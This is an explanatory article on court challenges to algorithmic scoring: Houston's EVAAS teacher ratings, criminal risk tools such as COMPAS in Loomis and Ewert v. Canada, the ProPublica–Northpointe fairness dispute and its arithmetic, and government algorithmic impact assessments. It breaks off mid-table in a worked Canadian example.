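Houston's school district, with more than 215,000 students, licensed the EVAAS system from the software company SAS in 2011, Courthouse News reported. EVAAS compared the growth of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error to produce an index, and teachers with an index below −2 fell in the lowest of five bands. The district first used the scores to award bonuses and later also to sanction teachers, according to the AI Now Institute.

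According to the court record in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of teachers whose scores it defined as ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. Over the next few years it reported removing 20% to 25% of these teachers each year.

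Four teachers had received letters saying that the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them for poor student progress or growth "as reflected by value-added scores", though the district maintained that it fired nobody on the score alone. The union identified 12 members in a similar position, who all resigned, retired or changed posts without going through termination proceedings. Because the teachers wanted an injunction and not damages, they only had to show a realistic threat to their jobs.

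SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district did not check the scores it received or pay anyone else to check them. It conceded that teachers who tried to recompute their own scores would fail. The teachers' expert, the economist Jesse Rothstein, could not reproduce the scores either. SAS tightly restricted his access to the code, but he still had much more access than any teacher would get.

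Even a proven mistake was hard to fix. The district told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, and that this could change other teachers' results. The scores depended on each other because EVAAS judged each teacher against other teachers' students, which the judge called a "house-of-cards fragility". To verify one score, a teacher would therefore need the data behind all of them.

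### Why only one claim survived

In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith threw out three of the teachers' four constitutional claims and let the fourth go to trial. His opinion separates two questions: whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, by its own method and from the right data, and whether a correctly calculated score measures good teaching.

The surviving procedural due process claim concerned how the scores were calculated. Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had since been destroyed, and the appeals court held that the controllers had a right to test them independently. Houston's teachers were arguably worse off, because nobody could recompute an EVAAS score without information that SAS kept secret, whereas a second laboratory can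 retest a urine sample if someone keeps it. Smith added that most states have procedures to check the accuracy of drug laboratories and similar high-stakes tests, but that no such procedures yet existed for value-added ratings.

The district replied that a hearing officer was free to ignore the score. Smith did not believe it, because the board's policy was to remove teachers with low scores.

The teachers lost on whether the score measured good teaching. They argued that EVAAS scores were biased by the type and size of class, were unstable from year to year, changed with the choice of test or model, and disagreed with other measures of teaching. Smith was willing to accept all of this for the sake of argument. But under rational-basis review, the lenient test that applied, a government only needs a conceivable reason to think that its policy serves a legitimate purpose. Rothstein had also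 agreed in a deposition that there was "pretty good evidence" of a correlation between the scores and teachers' effect on test results. That would be a modest concession in a policy debate, but under such a lenient test it was probably enough to defeat the claim.

The vagueness claim failed because teachers knew that a low score could get them fired. The equal protection claim alleged that the district made supervisors align their classroom ratings with EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and Smith did not see how it would classify teachers in the way the claim required. If the policy did exist, the classroom ratings could not be used to test EVAAS for errors, because supervisors adjusted them to match its scores. The teachers did not allege discrimination by race or sex, so the case did not raise the duty to validate in the Uniform Guidelines.

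### What the court decided about trade secrets

The district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas accepted this but held that the secrets did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. If a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." An agency may therefore be unable to fire people based on a vendor's scores if the vendor keeps its code secret.

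This puts the burden on the agency, which chose the tool and signed the contract. It doesn't necessarily require publication, since confidential access for a teacher's expert might be enough if the expert could reproduce the score. Smith decided only that the claim should go to trial. He issued no injunction, and his ruling could not bind other courts.

The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to fire teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge those scores, according to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union. It also agreed to set up a panel that includes teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The settlement does not require the district to validate scores, and its restriction on firing does not extend to bonuses. The district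 had already dropped its SAS contract in 2016, though it told the court it was still considering value-added products, including EVAAS. The local union's president expected the settlement to end firing by value-added score in practice, since no contractor seemed willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Florida and Tennessee: a blunt tool is enough

Florida's case shows how little rational-basis review requires. A 2011 law required at least half of a teacher's evaluation to be based on student growth. The state's model was designed only for teachers of English in grades 4 to 10 and math in grades 4 to 8. Most districts could not afford to build anything for other teachers, so they used the same scores for them. An art teacher's rating could depend on how students did in English and math, and some teachers' ratings depended on students they had never taught.

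Seven teachers and three local unions sued and lost. The trial judge, Mark Walker, doubted that anyone would find the system fair to these teachers, in a passage quoted by the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado. In *Cook v. Bennett*, the appeals court agreed that some results were unfair but said that a law can rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data." The court reasoned, and the teachers' lawyers had conceded, that officials could have believed that a good art teacher improves a whole school and that the model would capture some of the improvement.

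Under this ruling, a tool has to be capable of measuring something relevant, but the government doesn't have to show how well it does so. The court distinguished a 1972 case in which a Mississippi school district had required teachers to get a minimum score on the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admission test. Everyone agreed that the exam could not predict how well someone would teach, and the requirement was struck down.

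Smith recounted in the Houston opinion that two federal judges in Tennessee had reached similar conclusions about TVAAS, another SAS product. In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), which also involved teachers of untested subjects, the judge gave examples of truly irrational measures, including the test scores of students in Arizona and the record of the Nashville baseball team. In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), teachers who had not received bonuses objected that the state relied on results at a 68% confidence level. The judge answered that a civil trial requires only 51% certainty, so 68% must be rational.

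That comparison is mistaken. A 68% confidence level means a margin of about one standard error on either side. Even if the model is unbiased, about 16% of exactly average teachers will fall below that margin by chance. As with a fraud flag, the chance that a low rating is right also depends on how common low-performing teachers are. The outcome in *Trout* may still have been right, because the judge also found that the teachers had no property interest in a bonus. Without one, they couldn't make the argument that worked in Houston.

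### New York and New Mexico: wins under state law

Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher on Long Island, won her case in a different way. Her growth score fell from 14 out of 20 to 1 in one year, so she was rated "Ineffective", although her students' results had barely changed and were about twice as good as the state average. The next year she was rated "Effective" again. New York used growth percentiles, which rank a student's progress against that of similar students. This method was not strictly value-added (Education Week, 2016), but it had the same weakness with small classes.

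Lederman asked a state court to decide whether her score was arbitrary and capricious, meaning without a sound basis in reason or the facts. McDonough (2016), in *Matter of Lederman v King*, ruled that it was. One of her students had answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly, but the model had predicted an even higher score, and she received 27 points out of 100 for that student. The state had also decided in advance that 7% of teachers would be rated "Ineffective", however much students improved across New York.

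The state reasonably answered part of this by pointing out that high achievement is not the same as growth, and that in 26 of 32 cases Lederman's students had done less well than similar students elsewhere. But it could not explain the fall in her score from 14 to 1, and it barely defended the fixed percentages. The judge canceled her score but left the system alone, since the state had already suspended the use of such scores in employment decisions for four years. Unlike the federal cases, this one made the state explain a particular result, and its explanation was inadequate.

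The New Mexico case concerned a statute that required teacher evaluations to be objective and uniform. Judge David Thomson issued a preliminary injunction in December 2015, describing the system as "a Beta test where the teachers bear the burden" (Sawchuk, 2015, *New Mexico Court Halts Schools' Use of Teacher Evaluation System*). Districts combined so many factors that ratings were hard to compare. In *The Beginning of the End of VAM* (2015), the historian John Thompson, an opponent of value-added evaluation, collected examples from the ruling. One teacher had 160 students but was rated on 73 of them, and one district was using 63 different tests. The economist Thomas Kane testified that he could estimate the state's average error rate but not the error for an individual teacher.

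The injunction stopped the state from attaching consequences to the scores until it could prove they were reliable, valid and fair. This was the closest any of these courts came to ordering validation. Albuquerque's schools paused measures affecting more than 1,500 teachers, according to NM Political Report's *APS halts teacher punishments tied to test scores*.

The state never had to produce the proof. *New Mexico Lawsuit* (2019), a VAMboozled! blog post by one of the teachers' expert witnesses, recounts how the court kept postponing the trial. Before anyone had tested the scores in court, the newly elected governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, settled the matter in January 2019 by ordering an end to the use of the state test in evaluating teachers.

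Geiger (2020) later analyzed the data in a dissertation, *The Land of Disenchantment*, and found that ratings varied with the makeup of a school's student body, even after controlling for other characteristics of schools, classes and teachers. Value-added scores seemed to be the most affected and classroom observations the least. The same expert witness supervised the dissertation. Some of the pattern could also reflect real differences in where good teachers work. Still, the state could have done this sort of analysis before it attached penalties to the scores.

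### After the 2015 schools law

Much of the pressure to use these scores had come from the federal government. In December 2015 Congress replaced the No Child Left Behind Act with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which gave states more freedom over how they evaluate teachers. Many states changed their policies, but 34 still required some data on student growth in 2019, according to the National Education Policy Center. Only 24 states required standardized test scores in their growth measures, according to the Legislative Education Study Committee's *New Mexico Teacher Evaluation and Task Force Recommendations* (2020). Others used portfolios or local assessments.

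Texas also kept its growth requirement. After a 2017 agreement, the Texas Education Agency's *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas* told districts they could choose any "valid" measure, including value-added scores.

Houston's school district was back in court in 2023 over a new evaluation system. The lawsuit claimed that the district had not made its criteria clear, and a county judge temporarily halted the system (Community Impact, *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system*, 2023). The union dropped the case once the district adopted the state's standard appraisal system for that school year. In the district's current guidebook for teachers (HISD, 2025), a 45-minute formal observation is worth up to 30 points. Teachers can understand an observer's score more easily than an EVAAS index, but observers' scores also need validation. In Geiger's data,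 observations were the least biased of New Mexico's measures but still showed some bias.

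## Criminal risk scores in court in the 2010s

In the 2010s, American courts placed few requirements on the risk scores that judges consulted at sentencing. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed judges to use such scores without requiring a test on the state's own offenders. Canada's Supreme Court did require research into risk scores in 2018, because a statute obliges the country's prison service to use accurate information.

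### How answers become a score

To build a risk tool, researchers usually follow a group of people after release and record who gets arrested again. They look for facts that were more common among those who were rearrested and assign points to each one. Suppose a simple tool gives 2 points for being under 25, 1 point for each earlier arrest up to five, 2 points for a past probation violation and 1 point for being unemployed. An unemployed 22-year-old with three arrests and no probation violations scores 6. If the tool's makers start the "high" band at 6, he is rated high risk. With one fewer arrest, he would be rated medium.

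The forecast for a risk band is the rearrest rate among people in the original group who scored in that band. If 55% of the high scorers in that group were arrested again within two years, a defendant whose 6 points put him in the high band is also given a 55% chance of rearrest. In a county with different policing or services, only 35% of people with 6 points might be rearrested in that time.

Commercial tools are more complicated. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) covers ten areas of a person's life, from criminal history to friends and attitudes. Many items require a probation officer to judge how much room for improvement the person has, so two officers can reach different totals. COMPAS uses the criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Each score ranks the person within a comparison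 group. An 8 means the person scored higher than about 70% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

Courts and corrections agencies use risk scores at several points in a case. Before trial, a score may affect whether a judge releases the defendant and on what conditions. After a conviction, a probation officer can attach one to the presentence report, the background document the judge reads before sentencing. Prison staff use scores to set security levels and to decide whether to recommend parole. Probation and parole departments first adopted the tools to plan supervision and treatment. Using scores in sentencing is harder to justify, because a sentence also punishes past conduct, which a forecast of reoffending does not measure.

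### Indiana: a score may inform a sentence

In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of a 20-year-old who had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His LSI-R score was 41, in the "High Risk/Needs" category. The trial judge mentioned the score twice at the hearing and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

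Another Indiana court had recently written that judges abuse their discretion if they rely on a scoring model to determine a sentence. The supreme court disagreed and encouraged judges to use the tools, but it held that a score is not an aggravating circumstance and should not determine the overall length of a sentence. A judge may use a score to decide, for example, whether to suspend part of the sentence or what treatment to order. The LSI-R's manual supported this limit, warning that the instrument "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty."

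Malenchik also argued that nobody had shown the LSI-R to be reliable enough for expert evidence. The Indiana Supreme Court replied that the rules of evidence, apart from those on privileges, do not apply at sentencing. Due process still forbids a sentence that rests on unreliable information, but the court was satisfied by published research, including a study of offenders in Iowa. It cited a Pennsylvania study as contrary authority without discussing it, and did not examine how well the tool worked in Indiana.

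His lawyers also objected that the defense does not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing. The court thought it enough that a defendant can see the results in the presentence report and argue against them. This protection is weak when part of the score comes from an officer's opinion of the defendant's attitudes, because the defendant cannot tell which opinion to dispute.

### Wisconsin: a warning in place of a test

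The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American ruling on a risk score. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three scales. The presentence report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in the sentence, and the judge gave the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

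One of his three due process arguments was that he could not check the score's accuracy, because its maker, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the inputs, since the report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as 12 earlier arrests. He could have corrected a wrong arrest count, but he could not have learned whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. A year later, the Houston judge treated a similar gap as a possible due process violation.

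Testing could have made up for some of the secrecy, but Wisconsin had not completed a validation study of COMPAS on its own population. Two studies for California's prison department reached different conclusions. In 2007 Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. Three years later David Farabee and colleagues reported that the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not.

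That figure is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. A tool at 0.70 ranks about seven in ten such pairs correctly, so it can meet the usual standard and still make many mistakes about individuals. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson also cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did, which would mean the secret parts of the product added little.

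Loomis's second argument was that he had a right to an individualized sentence and that COMPAS scores people by group. The court agreed that COMPAS does this, quoting state guidance that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failure under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offense. It concluded that a judge can account for this by weighing the score along with other factors.

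Loomis's third argument concerned COMPAS's use of sex. Because the software's method was secret, the two sides disagreed about how it did this. The state believed that it compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and noted that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

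The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges may use a score to help decide whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it does not determine the answer. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. In practice, the permitted use is hard to separate from the prohibited one, because a judge who decides that a person is too dangerous for probation has usually decided on prison.

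Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry a written notice of these limits and of five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked its trade secrets to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
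- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and users must keep monitoring and updating such tools as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court required disclosure that a test was missing but did not order the state to carry one out. A judge who reads the notice learns that the score may be wrong for Wisconsin, but not in which direction or by how much, so it is difficult to weigh the score properly. Abrahamson would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would be hard for a trial judge, since the Wisconsin Supreme Court itself had struggled at oral argument to find out how COMPAS worked. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

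Loomis lost because the trial judge said afterward that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Most judges could easily say that about a defendant with a long record, so the remedy is weak once a sentence has been imposed. The company, now called Equivant, could present the outcome as a victory, and its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), a news report from the same week, put the warnings first.

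The Kansas Court of Appeals gave defendants somewhat more access to their assessments in *State v. Walls* (2017). A trial judge had used an LSI-R assessment in setting the terms of John Walls's probation but had let him see only a summary page. The appeals court held that this violated due process because Walls could not challenge the accuracy of information the judge had relied on. The ruling gives a defendant the answers and ratings behind the total score, which the Indiana court had thought unnecessary. These can help him find a mistake in his own record, but he would still need a validation study to find out whether the tool predicts anything.

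### Washington, D.C.: the tool as expert evidence

The one clear defeat for a risk tool came under the law of evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that expert evidence is reliable before they admit it. Judges consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The side offering the evidence must show that it is reliable. D.C.'s local courts adopted this approach only in 2016.

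The tool was the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY). An evaluator rates a young person on a list of risk factors and then judges the overall risk, so no software is necessary. The teenager in the 2018 case had pleaded guilty to robbery, partly because he had been promised probation. Richardson and colleagues report that he behaved perfectly while awaiting his sentence. Then his SAVRY result showed a high risk for violence, and probation was no longer an option.

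His public defenders obtained the questions and the instructions for using them. Some of the factors measured his surroundings or police attention as much as his conduct: whether he lived in a high-crime neighborhood, whether his parents had criminal records, and how often he had had contact with the police. A child in a heavily policed neighborhood is likely to score higher on all three even if he behaves no worse than others. The judge excluded the assessment because its only support in the case was the old study and the unpublished master's thesis. Psychologists had published other research on the SAVRY by then, and the AI Now Institute did not explain why that research carried no weight in the case.

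Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail *Daubert*, but the Wisconsin court declined to consider the argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing there. This matters because a missing study counts against the government under *Daubert*, while a defendant who relies on due process generally has to show that something went wrong in his own case.

The D.C. ruling had little effect beyond that courtroom. The judge knew of no other successful challenge and limited his decision to that teenager's case. He later rotated off the juvenile court, and his successors have ordered SAVRY assessments over the objections of defense lawyers. They reason that they can see the same information as the evaluator and give the result "appropriate weight". But a judge cannot tell from a teenager's school and police records how well the SAVRY turns them into a forecast.

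### Canada: a statutory duty to check

The Supreme Court of Canada decided *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) based on one sentence of the law that governs federal prisons. That sentence requires the Correctional Service of Canada to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible.

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy or the risk of violent and sexual reoffending. Their makers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners, and it promised to get an outside opinion but never did. In 2005 it told him that a review was under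 way, and two courts then dismissed his case as premature. At trial, there was still no evidence that anyone had finished the research.

Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were probably less accurate to some degree for Indigenous people, but could not say whether the problem was small or profound. Ewert therefore lost in the Federal Court of Appeal, which required him to prove that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results. He could hardly have proved this without the research that the correctional service had failed to do.

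The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that part of the decision by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the duty concerned the steps the service took, so Ewert did not have to show that any score was wrong. The service had known of credible doubts about the tools since 2000. It had studied whether some other tools had the same problem and stopped using those on Indigenous prisoners, which showed that such research was feasible. The statute also tells the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. The court held that, to keep using the tools, the service must at least research whether and how far they work differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the result, it might have to change how it uses them or stop.

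The government had argued that the duty covered only record keeping, and that a statistical score can predict well or badly but cannot be "accurate". The majority was not persuaded, because the government also defended the tools as objective and scientifically testable. The two dissenting judges accepted the record-keeping argument. They read the provision as covering facts such as age and criminal record, and thought a prisoner who objected to a method should ask a court to review the decision that relied on it. Their reading is plausible, since the provision never mentions research, but it would have sent Ewert back to a procedure that had failed him for years.

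His constitutional claims failed for lack of proof, much as the American teachers' claims had. To establish that the practice was arbitrary, he had to show that it had no rational connection to predicting risk, and a tool of uncertain accuracy may still have some connection. To establish discrimination, he needed evidence that the tools actually overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. Under the statute, however, the service was answerable for the lack of evidence.

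The court declared only that the service had broken the law. It did not cancel any decision about Ewert or set a deadline for the research.

Progress afterward was slow. A recommendation reproduced by Indigenous Watchdog called on the service to respond publicly to the ruling in 2019–2020 and to hire independent experts to study every risk tool it used in decisions about Indigenous prisoners. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's 2022 *Report 4—Systemic Barriers* found a similar failure with another tool, the Custody Rating Scale, which helps set a new prisoner's security level. The service had not validated the scale since 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners. Indigenous and Black people were entering higher security levels at twice the average rate of other prisoners. The government accepted the auditor's recommendations, and the Government of Canada's *Question Period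 Note* refers to work with outside experts on the scale and to a new classification process designed with Indigenous people in mind.

The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (March 2024) concluded that the scale still had predictive validity for Indigenous men when they enter prison. This finding does not by itself rule out the harm that worried the court. If the scale added five points to every Indigenous man's score, it would rank those men against each other as well as before, but more of them would go to maximum security. To detect that, a researcher has to compare outcomes for men from different groups who have the same score.

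### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016, two months before the *Loomis* ruling, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica made such a comparison for COMPAS. It obtained scores for thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. It counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants and 23.5% of the white defendants as medium or high risk (the false positive rates). Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of the Black defendants and 47.7% of the white defendants as low risk. Its errors thus tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants.

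Northpointe replied that summer that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge who sees a score does not know who will reoffend, it argued, and needs to know how often people with that score do. By that standard, the tool treated the groups about equally. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, a share known as the tool's positive predictive value.

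Both sets of figures come from the same data, and both are correct. In the sample, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. When reoffending rates differ between two groups, a tool that makes mistakes cannot in general perform equally for both groups on all these measures.

### Why the measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 300 will. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

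| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Positive predictive value | 300 / 500 = 60% | 180 / 300 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 300 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

A person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. This gap is mathematically unavoidable. At a predictive value of 60%, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Group A has more reoffenders to flag, so it also gets more wrong flags, and these fall on a smaller number of people who do not reoffend.

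In general, let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the positive predictive value, and FNR and FPR the false negative and false positive rates. Per person in the group, the tool makes $p(1-\text{FNR})$ correct flags. Each correct flag comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who do not reoffend, $1-p$, gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

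The FPR is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, FPR must also differ, unless the tool never wrongly flags anyone or never flags a reoffender. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, and the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

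An agency can choose which measure to equalize. If it sets the false positive rate at 20% in both groups and still catches 60% of reoffenders, the tool wrongly flags 100 people in group A and 140 in group B. Of the people flagged, 75% in A would reoffend, but only 56% in B. The agency could instead keep the predictive value at 60% and lower group A's false positive rate to B's 17%. The tool would then miss about 74% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of group B's. Either change may also require a different cutoff for each race, and American courts are very suspicious of government decisions that classify people by race.

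The arithmetic does not show that COMPAS was fair, because the reoffending rates it uses are based on charges and arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, some of the gap between 51% and 39% is due to policing. A tool can then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how dangerous Black defendants are. A larger sample would not correct this, because it would contain the same error.

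A legal duty to "test for bias" is incomplete unless it names the measure. The tool in the table passes a test of predictive value and fails a test of false positive rates. It also fails the four-fifths rule from employment law if not being flagged counts as being selected, because 50% of group A and 70% of group B are not flagged, a ratio of 0.71. A vendor allowed to choose the measure could truthfully report only the favorable result. The law must also specify what counts as reoffending, the period covered, the score cutoff and the groups to compare. For example, ProPublica's error rates would have been different if it had counted only high scores as a prediction of reoffending.

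The right measure depends on how officials use the score. If they jail people the tool flags, the false positive rate deserves great weight because it shows how the burden falls on people who would have done no harm. If they use the score to offer drug treatment, how often the tool misses people may matter more.

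## Impact assessments: the first proposals and Canada's rule, from 2018

Jeffrey Ewert won his case in June 2018 because a Canadian statute mentioned accuracy. Most people judged by an automated system had no such provision to rely on. By then, researchers in the United States had proposed a more general duty for agencies to publish an impact assessment before using a system. Canada made a version of this duty binding on federal departments in April 2019.

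### From audit trails to assessments

Many of the ideas go back to *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law review article by Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland. Citron described a benefits system in Colorado whose programmers had coded more than 900 rules incorrectly. The programmers unintentionally changed the law by mistranslating it into code, without the public notice and chance to comment that would have come with an ordinary regulation.

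Citron wanted such systems to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. A claimant could then see, for example, that the software had applied an income limit that was not in the regulations. Agencies would test the software on made-up cases designed by independent policy experts, to find where it departed from policy. Hearing officers would have to explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer's answer, because people tend to trust such answers even when they have reason to doubt them.

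Citron also argued that courts were miscounting the costs under *Mathews*. The expense of having an expert examine software should be spread across everyone affected by an error, rather than weighed against one person's benefits. If an examination costs $50,000 and uncovers an error affecting 5,000 people, it costs $10 per person. The Arkansas case later supported this argument, since experts for one group of plaintiffs found coding errors that had affected many other people.

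These proposals mostly concerned decisions that a system had already made. In April 2018 Dillon Reisman and three colleagues at the AI Now Institute moved the main check earlier. Their *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* borrowed from environmental law, which requires American agencies to study the effects of a major project before approving it. An agency would first assess its existing and proposed systems for bias and other harms. It would give outside researchers continuing access, because some harms appear only after a system has been in use for a while. It would tell the public which systems it had or wanted, and invite comments. People could then challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful system.

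The agency was to disclose its plans before it acquired a system, while it could still refuse a vendor that insisted on secrecy. Houston's school district had signed its contract first, and then could not check the scores it was paying for.

### New York's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City council member, introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. It would also have let people run their own data through the systems and see the results. After objections about security and vendors' secrets, the council passed a much weaker law, which created a task force to recommend what the city should do. The law did not require agencies to follow the recommendations, and it excused them from disclosing proprietary information or anything that might compromise public safety.

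The task force therefore had no power to demand a list of the city's systems, and it never got one, though officials described a few examples. The long argument about definitions probably made this worse, because the broadest would have put ordinary spreadsheets on the list. Two academic members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the council in April 2019 that they could not make useful recommendations without knowing which systems the city used.

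The official report, published in November 2019, recommended a central office to guide agencies, more public education and a framework for reporting on systems, but it did not evaluate any system the city was using. Mayor Bill de Blasio created a post for an algorithms officer the same day. In December the AI Now Institute, one of whose founders had sat on the task force, published a shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes*, with contributions from advocates and community groups. It described how the city had withheld information, and it called for binding rules on disclosure, purchasing and assessment, including rules for particular agencies. The two reports differed mainly on whether agencies could be trusted to manage the problem themselves. New York's experience supports the shadow report, since the city had not given even its own advisers a list of its systems. A 2022 city law required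 agencies to report each year on algorithmic tools they used.

Congress also considered impact assessments, but for companies. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to make large companies and data brokers assess their high-risk systems for accuracy, bias and privacy. Its sponsors introduced revised versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but none has become law. The bills would have put no duty on a state Medicaid agency, though they might have covered some of the vendors.

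### Canada's directive

Canadian officials presented their plan partly as a way to win public trust. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper setting out the proposal, cited an Ipsos poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable to use algorithms to decide who gets support such as employment insurance. The figure for immigration decisions was 28%.

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued the resulting Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It took effect on April 1, 2019, and departments had a year to comply. The directive is an internal rule, not a statute, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that breaks it.

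The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires every department to publish an impact assessment before using a system, and to update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system changes. The department must also develop processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias, and it must monitor the results, consult its lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. If a vendor owns the software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it.

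The rule covers more than machine learning. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to any system that replaces or assists judgment in a decision affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer makes the final decision. That includes fraud scores and tools that screen résumés for government jobs, but not programs that only apply an age limit written into a regulation.

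The guide's last exclusion covers software that follows legislated rules "in a manner that does not replace judgment". This is sensible for an age limit but could cause problems for a complicated formula. Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment with an algorithm and then tried to adopt the algorithm as a rule. A Canadian department that did the same should still have to assess its system, because the system replaced judgment, but the department could argue that the system only made the calculation the law prescribed.

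Other exclusions are larger. The directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays benefits to families. It also does not cover systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020, unless the departments have significantly changed them since. It therefore probably does not cover the version of the prison service's Custody Rating Scale that the Auditor General criticized.

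### Scoring a benefits system

The assessment is an online questionnaire. A department should complete it when starting to design a system and again before launch, and publish the second assessment. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Another 41 questions about safeguards produce a mitigation score of up to 77.

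Suppose a department wants a model that reads renewal forms for a disability benefit and decides whose payments to stop. Its staff might score it like this:

| Risk area | Maximum | Invented system |
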